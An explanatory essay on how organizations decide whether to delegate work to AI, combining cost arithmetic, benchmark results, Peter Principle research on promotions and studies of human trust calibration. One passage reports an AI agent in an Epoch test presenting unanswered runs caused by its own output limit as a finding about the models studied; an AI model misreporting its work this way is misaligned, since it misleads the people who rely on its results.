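# How organizations decide to hand AI systems tasks beyond their competence

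## What it means for a task to be beyond an AI's competence

A company employs clerks to check supplier invoices before payment. A software firm offers an AI system that will check the invoices and release the payments by itself, at a fraction of the clerks' cost but with somewhat more mistakes. The company has to decide whether to hand the work over.

Organizations have to decide whether to hand work to an AI wherever that work passes through a computer. Some hand over work that the AI cannot do well enough, and find out only afterwards. Others keep work that an AI would do at lower cost, even counting the cost of its mistakes. Both errors usually come from misjudging how often the AI would fail at that particular work.

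Delegation means giving an AI system the authority to carry out a task or make a decision. Asking it for advice that a person then weighs is consultation. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) makes the same distinction: someone who asks for itinerary ideas and then edits or discards them has consulted the AI, while someone who accepts its answer without revision has delegated. The distinction depends on what people do, whatever the official procedure says, so a clerk who is supposed to review the AI's approvals but clicks through all of them has in practice delegated the job. Responsibility does not pass to the AI in either case. Managers "delegate execution, not accountability", as the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis (2026) writes in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, an essay comparing AI agents with employees and outside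 suppliers.

Competence is harder to define because it depends on more than the AI. An AI is competent at the target task (the task the organization is considering handing over) if its error rate under real working conditions is low enough for the handover to be worth its costs. The invoice system might be competent on typed invoices but not on photographs of crumpled receipts. It might also be competent when a wrong payment costs $200 to correct but not when it costs $1,000, even if the software makes the same number of mistakes.

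### The decision rule

Simple arithmetic makes this precise. Let c be the cost of handling one case, e the share of cases that go wrong, and L the loss from each error. Write A for the AI and H for the human who does the work now. The organization should hand over only if

c_A + e_A·L < c_H + e_H·L

Suppose a clerk costs $12 per invoice and makes errors on 2% of invoices, while an AI costs $1 and makes errors on 5%. If each error loses $200, the full cost per invoice is 1 + 0.05 × 200 = $11 for the AI and 12 + 0.02 × 200 = $16 for the clerk. If each error loses $1,000, the AI costs $51 and the clerk $32. The two cost the same when the loss per error is 11 / 0.03, or about $367, because the AI is $11 cheaper per invoice before errors but makes three more errors per hundred invoices.

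| Loss per error | Clerk, full cost per case | AI, full cost per case | AI, if managers believe it errs 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $16 | $11 | $5 |
| $367 | $19.33 | $19.33 | $8.33 |
| $1,000 | $32 | $51 | $21 |

If managers believe that the AI errs only as often as the clerk, they expect the same losses from errors with either one, so those losses don't affect the comparison. The AI then looks $11 cheaper per invoice no matter how much an error costs, and higher stakes would not make these managers hesitate. At $1,000 an error, they expect to save $110,000 on every 10,000 invoices but actually lose $190,000.

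Solving the rule for the AI's error rate gives the highest rate the organization can accept, e_H + (c_H − c_A)/L. That is 7.5% at a loss of $200, 3.1% at $1,000 and 2.11% at $10,000. As the potential loss grows, the AI's lower cost makes up for fewer extra errors, and the organization has to know the error rate more exactly. A short trial can't measure it that exactly, because an AI with a true error rate of 5% will make two errors or fewer in about 12% of trials of 100 invoices, and so appear at least as accurate as the clerk.

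Over-delegation is handing an AI a task for which it lacks competence, so that the expected cost is higher than if the work had stayed where it was. Under-delegation is keeping a task from an AI that would do it at lower expected cost. Because both definitions concern expected cost, an outcome alone does not show whether the decision was good. On 10,000 invoices, the AI will make about 500 errors where the clerks would have made 200. If each error costs $200, the handover still saves the company $50,000, though someone who sees only the worst errors may call it a failure. If each error costs $1,000, the handover is a mistake, yet there is a 36% chance that the AI will process the first 20 invoices correctly. Over-delegation does not always imply negligence, because a manager can have respectable evidence for a 2% error rate and still be wrong.

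The rule is crude in some respects. It uses the same L for the AI and the clerk, although their mistakes can differ in kind. Spinellis points out that AI agents produce convincing but subtly wrong results, and that they work fast enough to turn a small misunderstanding into thousands of consistent errors. If the AI's wrong payments are harder to spot, or all go to the same fraudulent supplier, the AI needs its own, larger L. Its cost per case has to include whatever checking remains, and a company that lets its clerks go also loses the people who could take the work back. A manager can add all of this to the formula with a little effort, but can't apply the formula without knowing the error rate. One of Spinellis's reasons for refusing to delegate a task is that the manager has no way to evaluate the result.

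### Why competence is hard to read off

Published test results are the obvious place to look for e_A. They are plentiful, and they disagree.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing a handover directly. It used 240 paid projects, most from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. AI agents received the original brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In the same month Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) introduced GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, and reported that the best models were approaching industry experts in work quality. Both results can be right.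 Mazeika and colleagues read the high scores as evidence about particular kinds of task that many professions share, such as writing and web search, which leaves open whether an AI can complete a whole project.

Such figures also go out of date quickly. By mid-2026 the top score on the freelance projects was still under 5%, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*, a report for personnel managers. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) put the company's new model Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3%. A company that set its policy in the summer based on the older number was probably delegating too little by winter. Better models may not explain the whole rise since 2025. According to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, the earliest runs likely understated what the models could already do because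 of the conditions they worked under.

An AI whose work is acceptable 41.3% of the time can be competent enough for some uses, even though it fails more often than it succeeds. Suppose a buyer tries the AI first, inspects the result, and pays a freelancer the median $200 whenever the result is unacceptable. If the inspection catches every failure, trying the AI first saves money on average as long as the AI's fee and the inspection together cost less than 0.413 × $200, or about $83. In October 2025, when the rate was 2.5%, the limit was $5. But this buyer has not delegated the decision to accept each piece of work. Without inspection, nearly six in ten projects would reach the client in a state the client should refuse.

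In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leading models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this does not put the models 65% of the way to automation, since Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of the results if a person had submitted it. In one of them, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a small limit on output length that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models under test. An organization that used 35% as the error rate in its decision rule would have been badly wrong, because the rate by the employer's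 standard was 100%.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. That result depends to some extent on how Epoch chooses the tasks, because it removes those that an AI already does well enough. It had earlier dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. Delegating that step is sensible even though the AI sometimes fails, presumably because anyone can see a bad chart and ask for another.

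A further difficulty is that average scores don't show whether an AI succeeds every time or only most of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to get all four variants right on each of four runs, the average for those five fell to 86%. Claude Fable 5.2, despite its success on freelance projects, fell from 93.4% to 73.7%.

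The right figure to use depends on the task. Invoices are separate cases whose losses add up, so the single-try rate belongs in the rule. If an error loses $1,000, the AI needs to be right on at least 96.9% of cases, so the difference between 96% and 98% is decisive. The stricter figure is a better guide for a workflow in which one error ruins everything downstream. The pattern of errors also matters. The best model in the test, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors had been scattered at random, it would have been right 16 times in a row only about 70% of the time, but it managed 92.4% because it repeatedly failed on the same few questions. An organization can find errors of that sort and keep those cases for people. Across all 18 models, though, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to questions that a model got right on some runs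 and wrong on others, which are much harder to separate out.

The same test shows how much a model's competence depends on working conditions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right in 35.3% of families at its low setting for reasoning effort and in 67.6% at its highest, so a company that turns the setting down to save money gets a much less reliable system. The nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on text-only families and between 64% and 89% on those with images, so a company that tests the invoice system on typed files may overestimate how well it will handle photographs. A supervisor's sense of what is easy is little guide to what a model can do, because people's accuracy and the models' accuracy were negatively correlated across types of question (−0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while the models were weak at counting objects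 and reading text in pictures.

These numbers come from questions that Kelly and colleagues selected because some model had failed them, so they are not failure rates for ordinary office work. That may be why Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, reports from extensive use of Claude Fable 5.2 that its unevenness "is no longer about simple errors" and is therefore harder to describe. If Mollick is right, managers will learn less from spot checks for silly mistakes than they used to. On the base question of each family, people working alone with pen and paper answered correctly 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models did on a single try. A company that expects perfection from AI but never measures its clerks' accuracy will delegate too little to AI.

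### Who decides, and what might lead them wrong

One person rarely makes the whole decision. An executive signs the contract and announces that some of the work will move. A middle manager chooses which cases go to the AI and how closely anyone checks the results. Individual employees also delegate small pieces of work. Biswas and colleagues note that code editors and writing assistants offer suggestions that the user accepts or dismisses in a single action, and nobody records these as handovers. Vendors influence the decision when they ship a product with such a feature switched on by default or let it act without asking for confirmation. They can also change the AI after the sale. Spinellis lists silent changes in a model's behavior among the risks of depending on an outside supplier, and such a change can make a sound delegation unsound without anyone at the customer organization making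 a decision.

There are three main proposals for why organizations over-delegate to AI. The first is promotion on past performance, where an organization sees an AI do one job well and gives it a harder one, much as the Peter Principle holds that firms promote good workers until they reach a job they do badly. The second is cost pressure. The saving of $11 a case shows up in a budget at once, while the losses come later and often fall on another department or on customers. The third is miscalibrated trust, where the organization believes the AI is more reliable at the task than it is. Trust that is too low leads to under-delegation instead.

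The proposals can all be true of the same handover, but they call for different remedies. If managers have the error rate wrong, better evidence should help. A deployment gate requires that evidence by withholding authority from the AI until it has produced results that the organization specified in advance. If managers know the error rate and hand over the task anyway because someone else will bear the losses, more evidence will do little until they bear the losses themselves.

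## What studies of managers show about promotion on past performance

Firms have long had to guess from a person's work in one job how they would do in another. *The Peter Principle* (1969), a satirical book by Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull, mocked the results, claiming that "in a hierarchy, every employee tends to rise to his level of incompetence." In the book's account, employees who reach that level are no longer promoted and stay in jobs they do badly.

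Researchers give three explanations for why people promoted on past performance can do poorly in their new jobs. Their earlier results may have come from luck, or the new job may require skills that the old one did not. Firms may also knowingly accept weaker managers because the prospect of promotion makes the whole staff work harder. An AI system can also do well in a trial by luck or lack the skills for a new task, but the third explanation does not apply to it because it does not work harder to earn a promotion.

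### Luck

Lazear (2003), in *The Peter Principle*, argued that workers would perform worse on average after promotion even if firms chose them by the best possible rule. In his model, performance is the sum of lasting ability and luck, which is drawn afresh each period and averages zero. The firm sees only the sum. Workers who clear a high bar tend to have had good luck as well as high ability, so their average performance falls in the next period, an effect called regression to the mean. In Lazear's extreme case, a firm promotes everyone who tosses three heads in a row. One worker in eight succeeds, and seven in eight of those promoted fail when they try again.

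A sensible firm allows for luck when it sets the bar. Suppose that output is 1 + 0.5 × performance in the easy job and 1 × performance in the hard one, so that the hard job pays off for anyone above 2. Ability and luck both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The firm's best estimate of a worker's lasting ability is then

observed performance × ability variance / (ability variance + luck variance)

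The firm should promote when this estimate exceeds the payoff point, which can be written x. Rearranging gives

bar = x × (1 + luck variance / ability variance)

When luck and ability have equal variances, the formula puts the promotion bar at 4, twice the ability level at which a worker starts to produce more in the hard job than in the easy one. If the standard deviation of luck falls to a tenth of that of ability, the bar drops to 2.02. Lazear's computed figures are slightly higher, at 4.01 and 2.08.

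With the bar at 4, the workers who clear it have an average observed performance of about 4.4 and an average lasting ability of about 2.2. Their average performance halves after promotion, but the promotions were right on average because 2.2 is still above 2. However, about 39% of the promoted workers have lasting ability below 2 and would have produced more in the easy job. The firm also passes over about 94% of the workers who would have produced more in the hard job, because its records are too noisy to identify them. If it ignored luck and set the bar at 2, it would promote more than 30 times as many people, and their average lasting ability would be only 1.3. Lowering the bar therefore means passing over fewer workers who suit the hard job but promoting more who don't.

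The bar for promotion is above x only because most workers in this example suit the easy job. If most of them suited the hard job, the firm should set the bar below x.

Lazear thought that promotions usually turn out well enough, because firms would reverse mistaken promotions and demotions are rare. This is weak evidence, since a firm may also keep a poor manager to avoid humiliating them or admitting its error.

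Waiting longer to decide gives the firm a better estimate of ability, but able workers spend more time in the wrong job. In a three-period version of the example, Lazear found that a firm that waited for perfect information would produce 3.004 units per worker, against 3.000 for one that decided after one period. The advantage of waiting grows as luck becomes more important.

### Different skills

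The same model can describe jobs that require different skills. Lazear replaced luck with a skill specific to each job and assumed that a worker's skill at one job was unrelated to their skill at the other. A good professor, for example, may be a poor dean. The algebra doesn't change, so promoted workers are on average less able in the new job than in the old one.

The remedy does change, because a long enough trial averages out luck but not skill specific to the old job, which helps the worker every time. If ability and job-specific skill vary equally, the bar stays at 4 no matter how long the firm observes the worker in the old job, and only evidence about the new job can lower it.

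Promoting the best performers may be harmful when skills do not carry over at all from one job to the next. In *The Peter Principle Revisited*, Pluchino, Rapisarda and Garofalo (2009) simulated a hierarchy in which competence at one level had no bearing on competence at the next. Promoting the best member of each level significantly reduced the organization's efficiency, because it took people out of jobs they did well and put them in jobs where their ability was a matter of chance. This result follows from the assumption that competence does not carry over, so the simulation can't show how often real jobs differ that much.

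Managers seem to recognize the problem when it is obvious. Grabner and Moers (2013), in *Managers' choices of performance measures in promotion decisions*, studied promotions at a retail bank over several years. The bank's managers gave less weight to current performance when the next job involved different tasks, and relied more on their own assessment of the candidate. Sensible adjustments at one bank don't guarantee good promotions elsewhere. Grabner, Künneke and Moers, in *Promotion decisions and the adoption of explicit potential assessment*, describe a gradual move by some firms toward formally rating employees' potential for a different job separately from their performance in their current one.

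### Sales workers at 131 firms

The largest test of the Peter Principle comes from sales. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) uses records from a company whose software tracks sales and calculates commissions. They cover 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms between 2005 and 2011, of whom 1,553 became managers. Sales workers find customers and close deals, while their managers coach staff, set quotas and assign territories.

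The firms were more likely to promote strong sellers. A worker had a 0.23% chance of promotion in an average month, and that chance was about 32% higher for a worker with twice the sales of an otherwise similar colleague. In this occupation, doubling sales moves a worker only from the 50th percentile to the 67th.

Managers' performance was harder to measure because firms gave better sellers better teams. Benson and colleagues compared the same worker's sales under different managers, after removing changes that affected the whole firm that month. They credited each manager with the average change among workers who joined or left that manager's team. By this measure, managers who had sold twice as much before promotion had subordinates who sold 6.1% less. A typical manager had five subordinates, so the team lost almost a third of one worker's sales. The estimate is only borderline statistically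 significant, but it is slightly larger and statistically stronger among managers who took over a team other than their own.

The strongest sellers made worse managers than their weaker colleagues, which regression to the mean can't explain. If luck were the whole explanation, new managers would fall short of their earlier records, but the strongest sellers would still be the best candidates. A firm that raised the sales required for promotion to allow for luck, as Lazear's rule advises, would have ended up with worse managers.

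Comparing managers can still mislead, because firms don't promote at random. A weak seller who wins promotion probably has other qualities that the firm noticed, while the weak sellers it passed over might have managed badly. Benson and colleagues dealt with this by estimating the quality of barely promoted managers, who won promotion only because their firm happened to be promoting many people that month. If firms held everyone to the same standard, barely promoted strong sellers would manage about as well as barely promoted weak ones. Instead, subordinates of barely promoted managers from the top third of sellers sold about 40% less than under an average manager, and subordinates of those from the bottom third sold about 85% more. Both figures are imprecise, especially the second, but if there were no real difference between the groups, a gap this large would appear less than 1% of the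 time.

The firms' records also contained a useful predictor of good management that the firms did not reward. Workers who had shared credit for sales with more colleagues tended to become better managers, but they were less likely to be promoted than others with the same sales. Benson and colleagues call these results suggestive because the link between collaboration and good management was not statistically significant among workers who only narrowly won promotion. They also warn that if firms rewarded collaboration, salespeople could share credit with colleagues who had done nothing.

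To estimate the total cost, the study predicted who in each team would have made the best manager. Subordinates would have sold about 30% more under those people than under the managers the firms chose. Even a teammate picked at random would have been slightly better. Both predictions come from a fitted model and ignore any effect on staff motivation.

The working paper version of *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2018) used a sample of 214 firms. In that sample, doubling sales was associated with a 14.3% higher chance of promotion and a 7.5% fall in subordinates' sales, and the estimated gain from choosing the best managers was again 30%. How strongly firms favored high sellers evidently depends on the sample and the statistical model, but both versions show that firms preferred sellers who made worse managers.

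### Why a firm might accept worse managers

The firms may have had good reasons for promoting on past performance. Peter and Hull themselves recognized that promoting a productive worker gives colleagues a reward to work for. Sales figures are also hard to dispute, so a firm that promotes on them avoids suspicions of favoritism.

Benson and colleagues found some support for this defense. Workers passed over for a teammate with weaker sales were 23 percentage points less likely to be with the firm a year later than comparable workers who were not. Firms whose managers supervised larger teams, where a bad manager does more damage, gave sales less weight in promotions. So did firms that already paid high commissions and had less need to use promotion as a reward.

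These patterns suggest that the firms understood the trade-off, but not that they struck the right balance. The promotions made sense only if the extra motivation was worth at least the 30% of subordinates' sales that the firms gave up, and the study did not measure whether it was.

People may also work less hard after a promotion because they no longer need to compete for it. Lazear pointed out how to distinguish this from a decline caused by luck. If effort is the cause, those who lost should also slacken once the contest is over, whereas if luck is the cause, they should improve, since on average they had bad luck the first time.

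### Which parts of the analogy hold for AI

The main defense of promotion on past performance is that it motivates staff, which doesn't apply to an AI. A company that rewards an AI for accurate data entry by letting it release payments gets no extra effort from it, so if the AI releases payments badly, no gain in motivation offsets the losses. The people around the AI do respond to incentives, though. A vendor hoping for a larger contract may assign its best engineers to a pilot and move them elsewhere after the sale. Results will then decline for much the same reason that they do among newly promoted staff.

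AI also differs from a salesperson in that a company can copy it. A firm that promotes its best salesperson loses that person's sales, whereas a company can put an AI on a new task and keep it on the old one. The company therefore has one less reason to be cautious about expanding the AI's role. Copying also spreads mistakes more widely. In the firms that Benson and colleagues studied, a bad sales manager affected about five people, but a company can send every invoice it receives to copies of the same faulty system.

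Another difference is that a firm must usually make somebody the manager, so it only needs to know which candidate is best, even if none is very good. A company considering an AI can leave the work with its clerks, so it also needs to know whether the best product can do the work well enough.

The most helpful difference from promoting a person is that a company can try an AI in the new job before giving it any authority. The system can process last month's invoices, or work alongside the clerks without releasing any money (known as shadow running). Benson and colleagues needed an elaborate statistical method because nobody can observe how a worker who was never promoted would have managed. With AI, a company can test the systems it is inclined to reject as well as the ones it favors, to find out whether its selection method works.

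Luck remains a problem even when the company tests the AI on the right work. Suppose it tries an AI on 20 workflows, with 50 cases for each, and hands over the workflow with the best score. Unknown to the company, the AI's true success rate is 85% on all 20. The best score will be about 94% on average, but the success rate will fall back to 85% once the AI is in operation. At the earlier prices of $1 per case for the AI and $200 per error, the company would estimate from the test score a full cost of about $14 per case, below the clerk's $16, when the true cost is $31. Managers may then conclude that the AI has deteriorated when it has not changed. The lowest score will be about 75%, and the company may abandon that workflow although the AI is just as good at it.

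In practice an AI's true success rate will differ between workflows, so a high score carries some information. Suppose the true rates average 85% with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Luck in a test of 50 cases varies by about the same amount, as in the equal-variance case of Lazear's model. The company should therefore move any score halfway back toward the average, so a workflow that scores 94% probably has a true rate of about 89.5%. At a loss of $200 per error, the AI needs a true rate of at least 92.5% to match the clerk. Since the average here is not zero, the test score required for a true rate of x is x + (x − average) × luck variance / ability variance.

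| Cases tested per workflow | Score needed to expect a true rate of 92.5% |
|---|---|
| 50 | 100% |
| 100 | 96.3% |
| 200 | 94.4% |
| 500 | 93.3% |

The required score depends on what the company knows about similar work. If the AI succeeded on 95% of such cases on average, a score slightly below 92.5% would be enough, and requiring more would keep the AI from work it does well. A company that doesn't know the average can test the winning workflow again on fresh cases. The second score is free of the bias because the company didn't use it to choose the workflow. Retesting an AI usually costs little, whereas a firm that wants to reassess a salesperson has to wait for another year of sales.

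More testing on one task does not make up for its differences from another. Even a thousand typed invoices may reveal little about how well an AI will handle photographed receipts. Some parts of its record may still be more useful than its overall score, much as shared credit seems to have been more informative than total sales. An AI that reports a missing file during data entry is probably a better candidate for unsupervised work than a slightly more accurate one that guesses the missing data. Nobody has tested this on the scale of the sales study, so such behavior is worth considering but is not yet an established basis for choosing an AI.

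The study of sales workers can't show that companies over-promote AI in the same way, because the firms had a motive that doesn't apply to software. The bank's managers discounted past performance when they could see that the next job was different. Managers may not see such a difference with AI, since two tasks that look alike to a person can be very different for a model. Experiments on how people generalize from an AI's successes test how they judge whether tasks are similar.

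## How success on one task becomes confidence about another

Suppose an AI has sorted a company's supplier emails without trouble for a month, and a manager decides to let it check invoices as well. The manager has concluded from the first task that the AI is generally capable, and so expects it to succeed at the second. This reasoning works fairly well for people, because a clerk who can handle a hard case can nearly always handle an easy one. It works less well for AI, which can succeed at a hard task and fail at one that looks simpler.

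### The questions people choose to hand over

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied this reasoning with an online survey that collected 18,972 judgments. Participants read a question and estimated the chance that a language model would answer it correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in standard AI tests, on subjects including law, literature and logic puzzles.

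For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing an AI system's answer to one did not change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. When people's estimates did change, they changed in consistent patterns. A small language model trained on the judgments was given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that had not, and it could tell which was which 81% of the time.

Most tests score an AI on a fixed set of questions. In everyday use people choose the questions, and they choose according to what they think the AI can do. Vafa and colleagues express the difference with two averages:

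success on a fixed test = Σ p(x) · t(x)

success in use = Σ h(x | f) · t(x)

Here t(x) is 1 if the AI answers question x correctly and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the share of question x in the test, and h(x | f) is its share among the questions people give the AI f. A more capable AI answers more questions correctly, which tends to raise its average score both on the test and in use. But its successes may also lead people to give it questions it can't answer, which lowers its average score in use.

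Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn earlier. The calculus model is at least as good on every question. A user who tries the arithmetic model soon learns its limits and gives it only arithmetic. The same user sees the calculus model solve advanced calculus, assumes it can do all of mathematics, and gives it questions from all three subjects. With 100 questions in each subject, the arithmetic model answers all 100 of its questions correctly and the calculus model answers 200 of its 300.

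The calculus model gives the user 100 more right answers and 100 wrong ones, so the user is worse off with it only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this pattern in eight language models. They estimated what people would expect of each model after seeing one of its answers, then compared those expectations with the model's actual answers. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, ranked first when a wrong answer was no worse than a missed opportunity, but last when mistakes were so serious that a user should hand over a question only if at least 99% sure of success. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones when mistakes were that serious.

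The differences were small, however. At the 99% setting, GPT-4 scored 0.379 out of 1, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the highest score at 0.392. These scores mostly reflect how much people would doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong, and on those questions people would have given either model a slightly better than 60% chance of being correct. Nobody in the study handed over any work, and all eight models are now obsolete. The safer conclusion is that GPT-4's greater ability did not make its failures any easier to foresee.

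### Human projection

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer an explanation for such expectations. They call it human projection, which means assuming that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for an AI. In their model,

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

where λ runs from 0 for someone who doesn't project at all to 1 for someone who projects completely. A person who projects will see success on a hard task as strong evidence of ability, and failure on an easy task as strong evidence against it.

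Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of them and did about equally well on the problems people found easy and the ones they found hard. The 911 participants who predicted its answers gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest, so they overrated it on easy problems and underrated it on hard ones.

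Participants also learned from ChatGPT's results as the theory predicts. By the study's estimates, seeing it solve a problem that 87% of people fail raised expectations about 13 points more than seeing it solve one that 7% fail. Seeing it fail an easy problem lowered expectations about 5 points more than seeing it fail a hard one.

In a later experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI. Half of the problems were at grade-school level and half at high-school level. The AI succeeded 66% of the time at both levels, while people succeeded 78% of the time on grade-school problems and 23% on high-school problems. A colored border showed each problem's level, and participants learned after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. At the end, they decided, for a larger reward, who should solve ten more problems of each kind.

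| Who solves what | Successes on ten easy problems | Successes on ten hard problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People the easy ones, AI the hard ones | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |
| AI everything | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| People everything | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |

Half of the participants worked with an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and sample answers that appeared on the screen as if someone were typing them. The other half worked with the same AI, described as a "black box." Among those who had Morgan, 34% gave it both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of those who had the black box. Fewer participants chose the best split with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%).

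These groups had only 59 and 58 members. In an earlier sample of 309, the black box also made people less likely to give the AI everything, but no more likely to find the best split. Dreyfuss and Raux think that many participants in that sample had misjudged which problems people find hard, so they labeled the levels more clearly the next time. There is therefore stronger evidence that a less human-like presentation reduces over-delegation than that it improves decisions overall.

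Over-delegation was also the smaller mistake in this experiment. Giving the AI everything led to 1.2 fewer successes than the best split, while giving it nothing led to 4.3 fewer. Dreyfuss and Raux deliberately chose success rates that would make over-delegation likely, so the 34% figure is weak evidence of how common it is elsewhere.

Human projection can also lead people to avoid a good AI. In a field experiment with 905 current and expectant parents, Dreyfuss and Raux used real conversations with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and child-rearing. All participants saw answers that missed the question, but some saw misunderstandings that a person might have had, while others saw stranger ones. For example, an AI asked which car seat to buy might make the humanlike mistake of explaining where to install one, or the stranger mistake of recommending a brand of baby food.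 Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless. Yet only 39% of those who saw the stranger mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human ones. Dewey gave useful answers to most questions, so its odd mistakes were a poor reason to avoid it.

People also seem to project their own tastes onto AI, which matters for tasks that have no single right answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked participants to make choices about risk, delayed rewards and sharing money, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to people's choices than to the AI's. Individuals also tended to expect the AI to choose as they had, and those with more experience of AI did not predict its choices any better.

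He and colleagues show that this mistake can make a better AI harmful. Suppose doing a task takes a user 6 units of effort, while handing it to the AI would cause a loss of 28 units because the AI would depart from the user's wishes. The user recognizes only a quarter of that loss, expects 7, and rightly keeps the task. An improved AI then cuts the true loss to 20. The user now expects a loss of 5, hands over the task, and ends up 14 units worse off than before.

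### Why the choice may become all or nothing

Experience does not always correct human projection. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, a manager who projects completely knows how well people do at two kinds of work and sums up everything about the AI in a single number, its ability. They prove that this manager will never settle on using AI for just one of the two kinds, even when that would be best.

The formula that school testing often uses shows how this happens:

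ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

On a scale where people's ability is zero, the easy problems in the experiment have a difficulty of −1.27 and the hard ones have a difficulty of 1.21. If the AI solves 66% of the hard problems, the manager concludes that its ability is 1.87 and expects it to solve 96% of the easy ones.

| Where the manager tries the AI | What the manager sees | What the manager then expects | True rate |
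|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems | 66%, against 23% for people | 96% on easy problems | 66% |
| Easy problems | 66%, against 78% for people | 14% on hard problems | 66% |

If an AI does well on hard problems but fails on easy ones, a manager who starts with the hard problems will give it the easy ones too. One who starts with the easy problems will take them back and never try the AI on the hard ones, where it would have been most useful. Companies using the same AI can therefore delegate too much or too little depending on which problems they happened to try first.

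A manager who reasons this way will not discover the mistake by giving the AI both kinds of work. The AI solves 66% of the easy problems and 66% of the hard ones. No single level of ability can explain both results, so the manager settles on the level that fits best overall, which implies 90% on the easy problems and 42% on the hard ones. Both figures are higher than people's success rates, so the manager keeps giving the AI all the work. A manager with a low opinion of the AI can also go on not using it, because they never see results that could correct that opinion.

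This is an extreme case. More than half of the participants who worked with Morgan still found the best split, so most people either generalize only partly from one kind of problem to another or pay attention to the record on each kind. A manager who compared the AI's 66% on easy problems with people's 78% would see that people should keep doing the easy ones. Companies can avoid this mistake by recording results separately for each kind of work, if they also try the AI on work it doesn't yet do.

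### How beliefs carry over between different jobs

Biswas and colleagues tested whether people carry beliefs about an AI between tasks that have little in common. Their 240 participants worked with the same AI assistant on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. The tasks came in random order, with ten rounds of each. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer for them. They then learned the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right in the next round.

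Each additional 10 points in a participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy at the end of one task raised their starting estimate for the next by 3 to 4 points. Someone who finished the picture questions thinking the AI was right 85% of the time would therefore start the next task about 13 to 19 points more optimistic than someone who finished grammar checking with an estimate of 40%. Participants were also more likely to let the AI answer when they thought it was accurate.

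Feedback moved participants' beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, requires. If someone starts with an estimate of 70% and holds it as firmly as if it rested on ten earlier cases, one wrong answer should lower it to 63.6%. At the participants' rate, it would fall only to about 66.7%. A company that moves an AI from a job it does well to one it does badly, and relies on its staff's impressions, may take a long time to notice the poor performance.

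With real AI systems, some carryover of confidence between tasks is reasonable, because a model that writes good summaries probably has a better than average chance of writing good letters. Biswas and colleagues are therefore too strict in treating any carryover as a departure from rationality. The mistake is to carry over more confidence than the similarity between the tasks justifies. An experiment with scripted answers can't show how much carryover is justified for a real AI.

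A larger experiment may count against human projection. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors. The errors fell on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. But it was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

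The result conflicts with human projection less than it seems to. An AI that makes its three errors on the easiest diagrams has also succeeded on all the hard ones, so a person who projects has reason both to lower and to raise their estimate of its ability. Under the school-testing formula the two effects cancel out exactly, because the estimate depends only on how many of the ten diagrams the AI got right. When Dreyfuss and Raux measured how people's predictions changed, they showed each participant a single success or failure, so there was no opposing evidence to offset its effect.

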